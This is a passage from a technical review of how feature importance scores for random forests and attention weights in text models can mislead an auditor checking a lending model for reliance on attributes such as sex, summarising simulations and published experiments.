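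Attention weights can still be informative. If the value vectors in a one-layer network have similar lengths and directions, ranking words by weight will be nearly right, and the gradient theorem explains why the two measures often agree there. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the agreement may not hold in deeper models. Their analysis leaves out nonlinear steps between layers, and they expect approximation errors to accumulate when layers are stacked.

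### What the formulas leave open

The theory shows that these errors exist and often shows their direction, but it gives little indication of their size in a deployed model. Li and colleagues' bound contains an unspecified constant. If we set it to 1 for illustration, the bound is 0.87 for balanced trees with 10,000 cases, 50 features and at least 100 cases per leaf. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.25, so the bound doesn't rule out useless features receiving all the importance or none of it. The bound is useful for understanding the effect of changing leaf size, but not for judging any one forest.

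The exact results apply to simpler situations than an auditor will meet. Li and Melikechi's split of the credit involves two independent features, one continuous and one with two categories. The fever and cough trees show that gain can reverse a ranking, but not how often it does so in a model with 200 features. The attention examples depend on the lengths of value vectors, which training determines and a heat map doesn't show. Estimating how often a score would lead to a false clearance requires experiments in which researchers know or can directly measure what the model uses.

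## Simulated data: which features impurity importance ranks too high

In a simulation, researchers write the rule that produces the outcomes, so they know which features matter before they train a model. They can count how often an importance score ranks the right feature first. The 2007 experiment by Strobl and colleagues, which several later studies reused, resembles the auditor's problem. Only one feature is informative, and it has two values, fewer than any of the useless features.

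### Five features and 120 cases

Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. In the first version, no feature was related to the outcome, so a sound importance measure should have scored all five alike. In the second, only the two-category feature affected the outcome. The probability of a "yes" was 0.5 − r in one category and 0.5 + r in the other, with r set to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. They ran each version 1,000 times, with new data each time.

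When no feature mattered, impurity importance in a standard random forest strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. It still favoured them when the signal was strongest, with a "yes" for 30% of one group and 70% of the other. The informative feature's average score was only slightly higher than when no feature mattered, and the ranking completely failed to identify it. Counting splits also failed to identify it.

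Permutation importance did better. The table shows how often it ranked the informative feature first. Guessing would do so in 20% of runs. The unbiased forest is a conditional inference forest (explained below) in which each tree is grown on 63% of the cases, drawn without replacement. The last three columns give error rates on new cases, including the lowest rate any model could achieve.

| Rate of "yes" in the two groups | Ranked first, standard forest | Ranked first, unbiased forest | Error, standard forest | Error, unbiased forest | Lowest possible error |
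|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 23.4% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 45% |
| 40% and 60% | 49.7% | 72.8% | 48.2% | 45.8% | 40% |
| 35% and 65% | 77.0% | 94.3% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 35% |
| 30% and 70% | 95.6% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 33.8% | 30% |

Useless features had permutation scores close to zero on average, as they should. But in the standard forest the scores varied a lot from run to run, most of all for the feature with 20 categories, so a useless feature could rank first in any one run. An auditor usually has only one data set, which is equivalent to one run. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the shuffling with different random seeds. This shows how much the score depends on the shuffle, but not on the sample of cases.

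### How strong a signal has to be

Zhou and Hooker used the same five kinds of feature under easier conditions, with 1,000 cases and trees at most five levels deep. They increased the binary feature's effect in steps of 0.1 and averaged its rank over 100 repetitions. For a yes-or-no outcome, impurity importance ranked the binary feature first only when its correlation with the outcome exceeded about 0.2, which corresponds to outcome rates of 40% and 60% in the two groups. For a numerical outcome, the difference between the groups had to exceed 0.6 standard deviations of the noise, enough to explain about 8% of the variance in the outcome.

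Strobl and colleagues' strongest signal was a correlation of 0.4, yet impurity importance missed it. They had far fewer cases and did not prune the trees in their standard forest. Zhou and Hooker tested the effect of depth in a harder design, where only one of ten features mattered, a binary one, and the outcome rates were 45% and 55%. The binary feature's average rank was 4.1 when trees were three levels deep, but it ranked last in all 100 repetitions when they were ten levels deep.

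### The direction of error for a prohibited attribute

Organisations often record prohibited attributes using only a few values. In the Adult data set, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, sex has two values and race has five. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to these data and trained a forest on 5,000 people. Impurity importance ranked the random column third, above eleven of the thirteen real features. They warn that an analyst who screens features by impurity importance might judge gender unimportant compared with age.

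This bias can persist through a formal selection procedure. Li and Melikechi simulated 200 cases with 25 continuous and 25 binary features. Five features of each kind affected the outcome. The researchers then fed a forest's impurity scores into a procedure designed to limit the share of useless features among those it selects. At all but the strictest settings, it selected every continuous feature, including the 20 useless ones. It never selected a binary feature. An auditor who examined only the selected features would have missed all five binary features that mattered.

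The same weakness appears in lending data. Li and Melikechi added a shuffled copy of each feature to the German Credit data set, which has 1,000 cases and 20 features. The selection procedure was supposed to keep useless features to 10% of its selections, but with default forest scores it selected an average of 6.7 of the 20 useless copies. With scores from XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, it selected an average of 0.5.

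In these experiments, the competing features' scores are inflated, but the binary attribute's score is not necessarily near zero. In Li and Melikechi's model with two equally important features, the binary one still received a third of the total. A low rank is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores an attribute. Because useless features also receive positive scores, comparing the attribute's score with that of a useless feature of the same kind is more informative.

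Prohibited attributes with many values, such as age in years or nationality in a hundred categories, may instead receive inflated scores, so an auditor is more likely to raise a false alarm about them than to miss the model's reliance on them.

### Scoring splits on cases the tree has not seen

A tree's out-of-bag cases are the ones left out of its training sample. An obvious correction is to send them down the tree and recompute every impurity reduction from their outcomes alone. This barely helps, because a split cannot increase the weighted average impurity of new cases either. A useless split still gets a positive score by chance, and that score can be large in small groups.

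Zhou and Hooker's correction compares the outcome rates in the training cases with those in the new ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, they replace Gini impurity with

G′ = 1 − Σₖ pₖp′ₖ

where pₖ is the share of the group's training cases with outcome k and p′ₖ is the share among its new cases. They then calculate the reduction at each split as before.

For example, in the toy loan tree's training data, 90% of the better-off applicants repaid, with rates of 100% for the men and 37.5% for the women. Suppose the women's low rate was due to chance, and 90% of both sexes repay among new applicants. Before the split on sex, G′ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.18. After it, G′ is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10 for men and 1 − 0.375 × 0.9 − 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.60 for women. The weighted average is 0.84 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.18, so the split does not reduce G′. If the training pattern had held among new applicants,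 the reduction would have been 0.105, the same as in training.

Corrected reductions can be negative, so lucky and unlucky splits cancel out on average. Zhou and Hooker prove that a feature has an expected score of zero if it is independent of the outcome in every region that splits could create. In their five-feature experiment, the corrected score ranked the binary feature first even at the weakest signal they tried, a correlation of 0.1.

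Li and colleagues start from their covariance formula, which multiplies a feature's total contribution to each case's prediction by that case's outcome. They keep the contributions that the tree learned in training but average the products over the out-of-bag cases. In the toy example this also gives zero, because the men's contributions of +0.10 and the women's of −0.525 cancel when both groups repay at the same rate.

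Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, shows that the two corrections belong to one family. Each mixes the impurity of training and out-of-bag cases in its own proportions and combines the result with a penalty for the gap between the two sets' outcome rates. Loecher also multiplies each group's impurity by N/(N − 1), where N is the group's size, because impurity is otherwise underestimated in small groups.

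### Shuffled copies, separate tests and added noise

Another correction uses pseudo-features, which are shuffled copies of the real ones. A shuffled copy has the same values as the original, so it has the same chance of splitting well by luck, but it has no real connection with the outcome. The analyst grows a forest on the originals and copies together, then subtracts each copy's score from its original's score as an estimate of the part due to luck. Sandri and Zuccolotto proposed this in 2008, and Nembrini, König and Wright later developed a faster version for the R package ranger.

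Conditional inference forests change how trees choose their splits. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (Milletich, Downes and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in two stages. The software first tests each feature for an association with the outcome by shuffling the outcomes many times and counting how often chance produces an association at least as strong as the real one. If that happens in 4 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. With five features and an overall error rate of 5%, a feature needs a p-value below 0.01 to qualify, and the software picks the one with the lowest. It looks for the best place to divide that feature only after choosing it, so having many possible cutpoints no longer makes a feature more likely to be chosen.

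This procedure guarantees a limit on the chance of a split only when every feature tested in a group is useless and the choice of features and number of shuffles did not depend on the outcomes. Milletich and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't extend to groups where some features matter, or to the finished tree or forest. The tests are also slow. The faster implementation they examined stops testing once the result is clear enough, and turning that shortcut off made training take 4.0 to 8.4 times as long.

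Li and Melikechi's remedy is to add a tiny random number to every category code before training. A binary column then has as many distinct values as a continuous one, so a tree can split on it repeatedly. In their simulation with independent features and linear effects, the probability that an informative feature outscored a useless one rose from 0.80 to 0.94. The remedy equalises the inflation but doesn't remove it, because the binary feature's importance now also includes credit for fitting noise.

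The table compares two experiments with deep trees and yes-or-no outcomes. One is Zhou and Hooker's ten-feature design. The other, by Li and colleagues, had 1,000 cases and 50 features with 2 to 51 values each. Its five relevant features were always among the ten with the fewest values. A probability of 0.5 in the last column is no better than guessing.

| Score | Average rank of the informative feature out of ten (Zhou and Hooker) | Probability that a relevant feature outscores a useless one (Li and colleagues) |
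|---|---|---|
| Default impurity importance | 10.00 | 0.12 |
| Impurity recomputed from out-of-bag outcomes alone | not tested | 0.18 |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 1.69 | 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues' correction | not tested | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-features (ranger) | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| Conditional inference forest | 1.88 | 0.65 |
| Permutation importance | not tested | 0.49 |
| Global SHAP score | not tested | 0.55 |

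Default impurity importance did far worse than guessing in the second experiment because the design gave the relevant features few values. Permutation importance did no better than guessing because the forest was hardly accurate to begin with, so shuffling a relevant feature barely lowered its accuracy. Permutation importance improved when Li and colleagues strengthened the signal. The results also depend on the details of each design. When Loecher reran this simulation with slightly different settings, Zhou and Hooker's correction reached 0.78, or 0.92 with the adjustment for group size.

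The corrections can also disagree on real data. Li and Melikechi predicted survival among 306 bladder cancer patients from 425 features. One feature was the cancer's stage, an established predictor that has three values in these data. Over 50 random seeds, stage had a median rank of 36 by default impurity importance, 2.5 by Zhou and Hooker's correction, 1 with added noise and 40.5 in a conditional inference forest.

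Some corrected scores describe a different model from the one the auditor is examining. Zhou and Hooker's method and that of Li and colleagues can rescore a bank's existing forest if the bank recorded which cases each tree left out or can supply new cases. The other three methods require training a different forest, which may use sex differently from the bank's.

### The same bias in SHAP scores

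Analysts often summarise a whole model by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over many cases. Loecher tested these global scores in Strobl and colleagues' design, with outcome rates of 35% and 65%, and found the same strong preference for the continuous feature and those with many categories. On the Titanic data, passengers' ID numbers received a sizeable SHAP score. An auditor might not expect this bias, because SHAP values describe a model's output and are consistent in the sense that Lundberg and colleagues proved.

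*Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (Loecher and Wu, 2021) compares SHAP values with the simpler per-case contributions used in the covariance formula for impurity importance on 164 data sets. For random forests, the two were almost interchangeable, so SHAP values may inherit the bias from the trees themselves.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, replace each SHAP value with the range it could take if a few cases with unknown outcomes were added to the leaves of a trained forest. Using the low end of the range reduced the scores of useless features with many categories. In a test with 2,000 cases and 50 features, the probability that an informative feature outscored a useless one was 0.82 for ordinary SHAP scores, 0.83 for the low end, 0.81 for the high end and 0.85 for a version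 based on out-of-bag cases. These are averages over only five repetitions, so the differences may be due to chance.

The high end suits an auditor better, even though it ranked features slightly less well. Zhu and colleagues call it the "safe" score and designed it to keep features that might matter. They caution that a feature with a small score may still contribute non-negligibly to a model's predictions.

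### Shuffling creates cases that could not exist

Permutation importance has its own weakness when features are related. If an analyst shuffles pregnancy status in a data set that also records sex, many of the resulting cases are pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch (2019) give this example in *Please Stop Permuting Features* and argue that shuffling forces a model to extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of retired children and note that calculating SHAP values can also create impossible cases.

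Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance should have ranked all five equally, and it did for linear regression. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

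To explain this, they trained forests on two correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. The predictions followed the first feature in regions with training cases, but depended on both features in regions without any, such as at high values of the first and low values of the second. Shuffling the second feature moved many cases into these empty regions and changed their predictions, so the feature looked important even though it didn't affect the outcome.

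The forest does rely on the second feature, but mainly for combinations that hardly ever occur. Whether this matters depends on whether the bank will see applicants with those combinations, and auditors can't tell that from a single importance score.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricted shuffling to keep the cases realistic. In one version, the analyst transforms each feature to have a bell-shaped distribution, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the part the prediction doesn't explain, and converts the result back. The resulting importance score measures only the information that the other features lack, so an attribute with close proxies can score low even if the model uses it.

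### Relevant to the outcome or used by the model

Most of these studies judge importance scores by whether the features are relevant to the outcome. Li and colleagues define a noisy feature as one independent of the outcome, and count it as an error when such a feature outscores a relevant one. Loecher calls the importance of passenger ID in the Titanic forest spurious because an ID number has no effect on survival, but an auditor still needs to know whether the forest uses the ID.

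Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, explicitly define a feature's importance by the true relationship between the features and the outcome, and treat the trained model as a means of estimating that relationship. If a model's bad extrapolation raises a feature's score, they count the increase as bias, though to an auditor that extrapolation is part of how the model behaves.

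Strobl and colleagues' reported error rates show that forests do use noise. At the strongest signal, the best possible rule uses only the two-category feature and is wrong 30% of the time. Predictions that differ from the rule's are wrong 70% of the time. The standard forest's error of 40.3% therefore means it departed from the rule in about 26% of cases, since 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.26 ≈ 0.403. The unbiased forest did so in about 10%. Nearly all of these departures must have come from the four useless features. The impurity ranking was wrong about the population, but its high scores for those features partly reflected the forest's use of them.

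A corrected score can remove this evidence. In the toy example where new men and women repay at the same rate, both out-of-bag corrections give sex a score of zero, yet the tree still refuses every woman. Permutation importance has the same problem, because if an analyst shuffles recorded sex among the better-off applicants, the tree refuses a different 8 people out of 50 but makes the same number of mistakes on average. An auditor who relied on any of these scores would wrongly clear the tree.

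A measure computed without outcomes avoids this mistake. Borgonovo and colleagues describe an index equal to half the average squared change in a model's output after replacing a feature's value with one drawn at random from the data. They cite a proof that the index is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. In the toy tree, reversing recorded sex for all 100 applicants changes 50 decisions, regardless of which applicants later repay.

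This kind of false clearance is most likely for prohibited attributes with many values, because trees often split on them by chance. A forest might use nationality or exact age to memorise past defaults, and a corrected score would then treat that use as noise. Trees are less likely to split on recorded sex by chance, so the corrections are safer there, and they also fix its unfairly low rank when sex predicts the outcome. The success rates in these simulations measure how well a score finds relevant features, so an auditor cannot treat them as rates of false clearance.

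## Experiments that change the attention of trained models

In 2019, researchers began to measure how often attention maps mislead in practice, using trained text classifiers. They compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, and they overwrote those weights to see whether the prediction changed. The results started a dispute over whether attention explains anything, which later work has extended to large language models.

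### Attention compared with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace trained networks on ten data sets. The tasks included judging film reviews, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news articles and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main results come from a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector per position for the attention layer to combine. For comparison, they trained a simpler network that transforms each word on its own before the attention layer averages the results.

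For every test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the average τ for attention. A range means that the average differed between predicted classes.

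| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Deletion, recurrent network | Gradients, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Range over all tasks | 0.08–0.47 | 0.05–0.44 | 0.48–0.84 |

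The recurrent network's best value, 0.47, means that attention and gradients ordered only about three in four word pairs the same way. A value of 0.08 means they agreed on 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The simple network did better because each of its vectors carries information from only one word. A recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer, which has much the same effect as stacking attention layers. The vector at "film" may carry information from "waste", three words later, but a heat map colours only "film".

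Long texts contain many words that hardly matter, and the more or less random ranking of these words lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness but point out that it should lower the agreement between gradients and deletion just as much. On all but one data set, gradients agreed with deletion better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace also concede that attention might match the other measures only for the top few words. That would be of limited use to an auditor, who has to worry about influential words with small attention weights.

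### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then ran a trained network on a text and, without changing the text, kept the vectors fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among positions 100 times. In many texts, shuffling barely changed the output even though one word had a large share of the weight. For the hostile film review in which "waste" stood out, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

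Jain and Wallace also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while shifting the prediction by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. For the film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the network still gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the original ones was close to that maximum.

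Diabetes was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had the disease, moving the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are almost enough to identify the diagnosis. Attention maps may be more dependable when the evidence is concentrated in a few words like this.

These tests show that more than one heat map is compatible with a prediction, but not that the network ignores the word "waste". If every vector in a recurrent network carries some information about the whole review, almost any average of those vectors will produce the same verdict, even if "waste" determined all the vectors.

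### Deleting the items with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard. They tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not how those vectors relate to words. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted ratings from reviews of films, products and businesses. In the main design, attention combines the words of each sentence and then the sentences, and the tests concern the sentences. To delete a sentence, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1.

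One experiment compared deleting the sentence with the highest attention weight to deleting a random one. In 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the data set, neither deletion changed the model's decision. When only one deletion changed it, that was usually the deletion of the top sentence. For the Yahoo questions, this happened in 8.7% of cases, while only the random deletion changed the decision in 1.3%. Attention weights therefore contain some information about importance. But even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher than the random one's, the two deletions often had nearly the same effect on the output.

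Part of the reason is that an input can contain the same information more than once. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic. If deleting one item has no effect, the model may be ignoring that item or may be getting the same information from another. If "she" and "her" are each enough to lower an applicant's score, deleting only one leaves the score unchanged, and an auditor who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

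Serrano and Smith deleted items in ranked order, from the top, until the model's decision changed. The fewer deletions this took, the better the ranking. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and ranking by the weight multiplied by its gradient. Sixteen of their models had an encoder, which mixes information between positions before the attention layer. In ten of these, ranking by gradient took fewer deletions than ranking by attention in more than half of the test cases. In all sixteen, it took fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as it took more.

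The encoder was again a large part of the problem. Without one, attention did about as well as gradients or better. As words were removed, decisions changed much sooner with an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words than with a recurrent one, which can spread a word's information across the whole text. In networks with a single attention layer over hundreds of words, the decision often survived until a large share of the words had been removed, and a short list of highlighted words cannot explain such a decision, however the words are ranked.

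The correct benchmark for an importance ranking would be the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text. Serrano and Smith do not treat the gradient ranking as a substitute for that benchmark. It found a smaller set than the attention ranking did, which proves that the attention ranking was not the best one but does not show how good the gradient ranking was.

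### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention weights correlate weakly with gradient and deletion measures, but they object to how Jain and Wallace altered the weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce them. The average film review in these data has 179 words, which leaves a lot of freedom to find weights that give the same single output.

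The same objection applies to other interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states it as a formal condition: an intervention is valid only if the model encountered such altered states during training or was explicitly trained to handle them. A recurrent network with shuffled weights fails this condition because its output reflects a combination of parts that training never produced.

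Wiegreffe and Pinter also question what the critics mean by "explanation". Alternative explanations do not refute one that only has to be plausible, meaning that it gives people a sensible account of a decision, but they are a serious problem for one that has to be faithful. An auditor who certifies a model needs a faithful explanation, so the plausibility defence does not help, but their objection to detached weights still applies.

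Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same recurrent design and six of the same data sets. In the first, they replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the network. F1, a measure of accuracy on the positive class with a maximum of 1, hardly fell on the two news tasks (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), but on diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news tasks. One of these, hockey against baseball, had produced the lowest correlations in the table above, so the most striking evidence against attention came from a task where attention made little difference.

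For the second test, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights were very similar across networks on short film reviews but varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. This variation makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found on those summaries less surprising.

In the third test, a simple network that processes each word without its context used a fixed set of attention weights. If the weights mark useful words, they should help the network. The table gives the network's F1 scores. The last row uses weights from an adversary, a network trained to imitate the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's.

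| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than any others except on anaemia, where the adversary's weights helped equally. Trained attention is therefore not arbitrary. But the test measures relevance, since it shows that the highlighted words help a second network predict the outcome. It doesn't show that the first network relied on those words, or that it didn't rely on others.

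The fourth test examined the adversaries, which were easy to find. The objection to detached weights does not apply to them, because each computes its own. On long film reviews, an adversary whose weights diverged from the original's by 0.615 had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its predicted probabilities differed by about two percentage points on average. On diabetes, a comparable divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. But an adversary is a different network, so it may also use the words differently. It shows that models with matching predictions can have very different attention maps, but does not settle whether the original map was wrong.

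A later defence of attention, *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), replaces the raw weights with "efficient" weights designed to be identifiable, meaning that the output determines them uniquely. It argues that critics should test these weights instead. It also finds that in classification the efficient weights are not very different from equal ones. That would explain why equal weights did so well on the news tasks, and it would mean that many of the bright spots on a classifier's heat map have little effect on its output.

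### High weights that count against the prediction

Most of these tests measure how strongly an input affects a prediction, but not whether it supports or suppresses that prediction. In 2022, *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* argued that a faithful explanation should show both: the size of a score should match the input's importance, and its sign should match the direction of its effect. Attention weights have no sign, so a heat map can present the strongest evidence against a decision as the reason for it.

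Suppose a model approves a loan application with a score of +0.4. A long employment record contributes +0.9, and the applicant's sex contributes −0.5 and has the largest attention weight. Someone reading the attention map would conclude that the applicant's sex helped her. Deleting the word that states her sex would raise the score to +0.9 if nothing else changed, and the model would still approve the loan. An auditor who counts only changed decisions would therefore find no effect and miss a penalty that might turn a slightly weaker application into a refusal.

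Some remedies create a similar gap. Several methods multiply attention weights by gradients and set negative gradients to zero, which leaves only support for the chosen outcome. In the loan example, such a score for "approve" would omit the applicant's sex. An auditor who uses these methods should compute the score for every possible outcome.

### Contribution weights in large language models

Mondal and Jagtap report that attention weights are still widely used to debug and analyse models, so the question still matters beyond recurrent networks. Researchers have also tried to test more strictly what an intervention on a language model achieves. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a design for models with up to 3.2 billion parameters that first verifies that the intervention has moved attention, by 16% to 24% of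 the total, and then checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first step, if behaviour did not change, the reason could simply be that the attention never moved.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, build on the point that an attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector. Their contribution weight measures what share of the layer's output a token supplies:

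c = α · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, v)

Here α is the attention weight, v is the token's value vector after the head's final transformation, and o is the output of the whole layer. The cosine is 1 if v points in the same direction as o, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if v points against o, which makes the token's contribution negative. Contributions in a layer sum to 1.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but supplied only 14% of the output. For the other tokens, the attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contributions. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector raised this share to 58%, while multiplying it by the cosine instead raised the share to 83%. Direction therefore matters more than length, but an attention map doesn't show either of them.

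These percentages compare attention with the new measure, not with the model's behaviour. To test behaviour, Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from four models with seven or eight billion parameters by setting the tokens' value vectors to zero in every layer. They removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens first and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as a language model predicts text less well. If a ranking is accurate, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and removing the bottom ones should raise it very little. On school mathematics problems, raw attention was the worst of four rankings by both criteria. Including the length of the value vector improved it, and contribution weights did best at every removal rate. With contribution weights, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its normal accuracy on several question-answering tests after more tokens were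 removed.

These results call for caution, partly because the test particularly suits contribution weights, which measure the effect of the value vectors it removes. The main experiment also protected attention sinks, the high-weight positions with little content, from removal. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse at once. They count this against attention because sinks carry no meaning from the text. By the usual logic of deletion, it would count in attention's favour, because the models evidently depend on those tokens. The ranking of methods thus depends partly on which kinds of dependence a researcher counts.

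Even a perfect contribution weight would apply only to a position inside one layer, so an auditor would still have to trace that position's content back to the pronoun or postcode in the input.

Whole attention heads can mislead in the same way as single tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that switch off one head at a time. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 144 heads of BERT, a language model widely used for classification. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important, and removing some prominent heads had a negligible effect. In the same year, Voita and colleagues found that heads with high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, whereas heads with lower average attention that respond to rare words were essential for unusual inputs.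 The rare-word heads matter to auditors because the name of a small ethnic group may appear only rarely in a model's inputs, and a head that responds to it would look unimportant in any average over ordinary texts.

Kadem and Zheng add that removing heads one at a time has the same problem with duplicates as removing sentences, since two heads may perform the same function.

### Extracting usable scores from attention

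Even if raw attention weights are unreliable, better processing might recover something useful from them with little computation. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, propose a score called MACS. For each input token, MACS takes the highest attention weight that any head gives it in each layer, multiplies that weight by 0.8 and adds 0.2, then multiplies the results across layers. Tokens that keep a strong connection to the output through all layers get high scores.

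They tested it with LLaMA-3.1-8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. The second column of the table shows how well each method ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. The third shows faithfulness, measured as how much more the model's reply was damaged by hiding the tokens the method ranked most important than by hiding those it ranked least important. The last column gives the slowdown on a separate summarising task. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time, and AttnLRP traces the output back through the network using fixed rules.

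| Method | Finding the answer | Faithfulness | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 | not applicable |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 59% |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 78% |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 53% |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 23% |

Rollout was only slightly better than chance at finding the answer. MACS matched AttnLRP on faithfulness within the margin of error and slowed the model less than half as much. Attention evidently contains usable information about which passage a model draws on. However, the scores for finding the answer are somewhat too high, because Lan and colleagues score each method at its best moment during the reply, which nobody could identify without already knowing the answer.

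The multiplication also gives low scores to tokens that receive strong attention only briefly. In a made-up model with three layers, a word with a top weight of 0.5 in each layer scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. A word with top weights of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 scores only 0.96 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.055, although one head in the first layer takes almost all its content from that word. A model could read an applicant's sex in one layer and use it in later layers. MACS is a reasonable way to find the source of an answer, but a low score is weak evidence that a model ignores a word.

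Combining attention weights with gradients identifies important words better than processing the weights alone. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested both approaches on BERT classifiers of film reviews and news by removing the words each method ranked highest, or keeping only those. Scores from attention weights alone were clearly weaker than scores from weights multiplied by gradients. One version of the gradient method performed about as well as SHAP and needed only one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SHAP needs many passes. They present this version as a Shapley value but show that it reduces to a rescaled sum of weight times gradient, so the gradient must account for the improvement.

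GAE, a popular method of this kind, multiplies attention by gradients in each layer and then multiplies the layers together, as rollout does. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) objects that the first step changes what the numbers mean. Attention weights are proportions, which can be multiplied along a path, but weighting them by gradients turns them into amounts contributed to the output. Multiplying two such amounts doesn't give a contribution, just as multiplying metres by metres doesn't give a distance. If typical contributions are around 0.01, the product for a path through two layers is 0.0001, so the indirect paths that rollout was meant to trace almost disappear.

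Rule-based methods such as AttnLRP also depend on arbitrary choices. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows on a small model that these rules can give different scores depending on how one groups the multiplications, even though the output is the same. In BERT, a simpler variant that treats attention weights as constants agreed better with deletion than AttnLRP did. AttnLRP's good result in the table therefore may not hold for another model or test.

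In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to judge each token's importance from its 24 attention values in the last layer of BERT. The network learned from words that human annotators, or in some cases another language model, had marked as justifying a label. On tasks it had not trained on, it matched human choices better than thirteen other methods did. For hate speech, its F1 was 0.473, against 0.396 for the next best method.

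Agreement with human choices measures plausibility. A network trained to match those choices learns to highlight words that people consider good reasons. Few annotators would mark an applicant's sex as a good reason to refuse a loan, so the network might hide the kind of reliance an auditor is looking for. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found almost no correlation between agreement with human choices and faithfulness in the three language models where they tested for it, with coefficients below 0.04 in absolute value.

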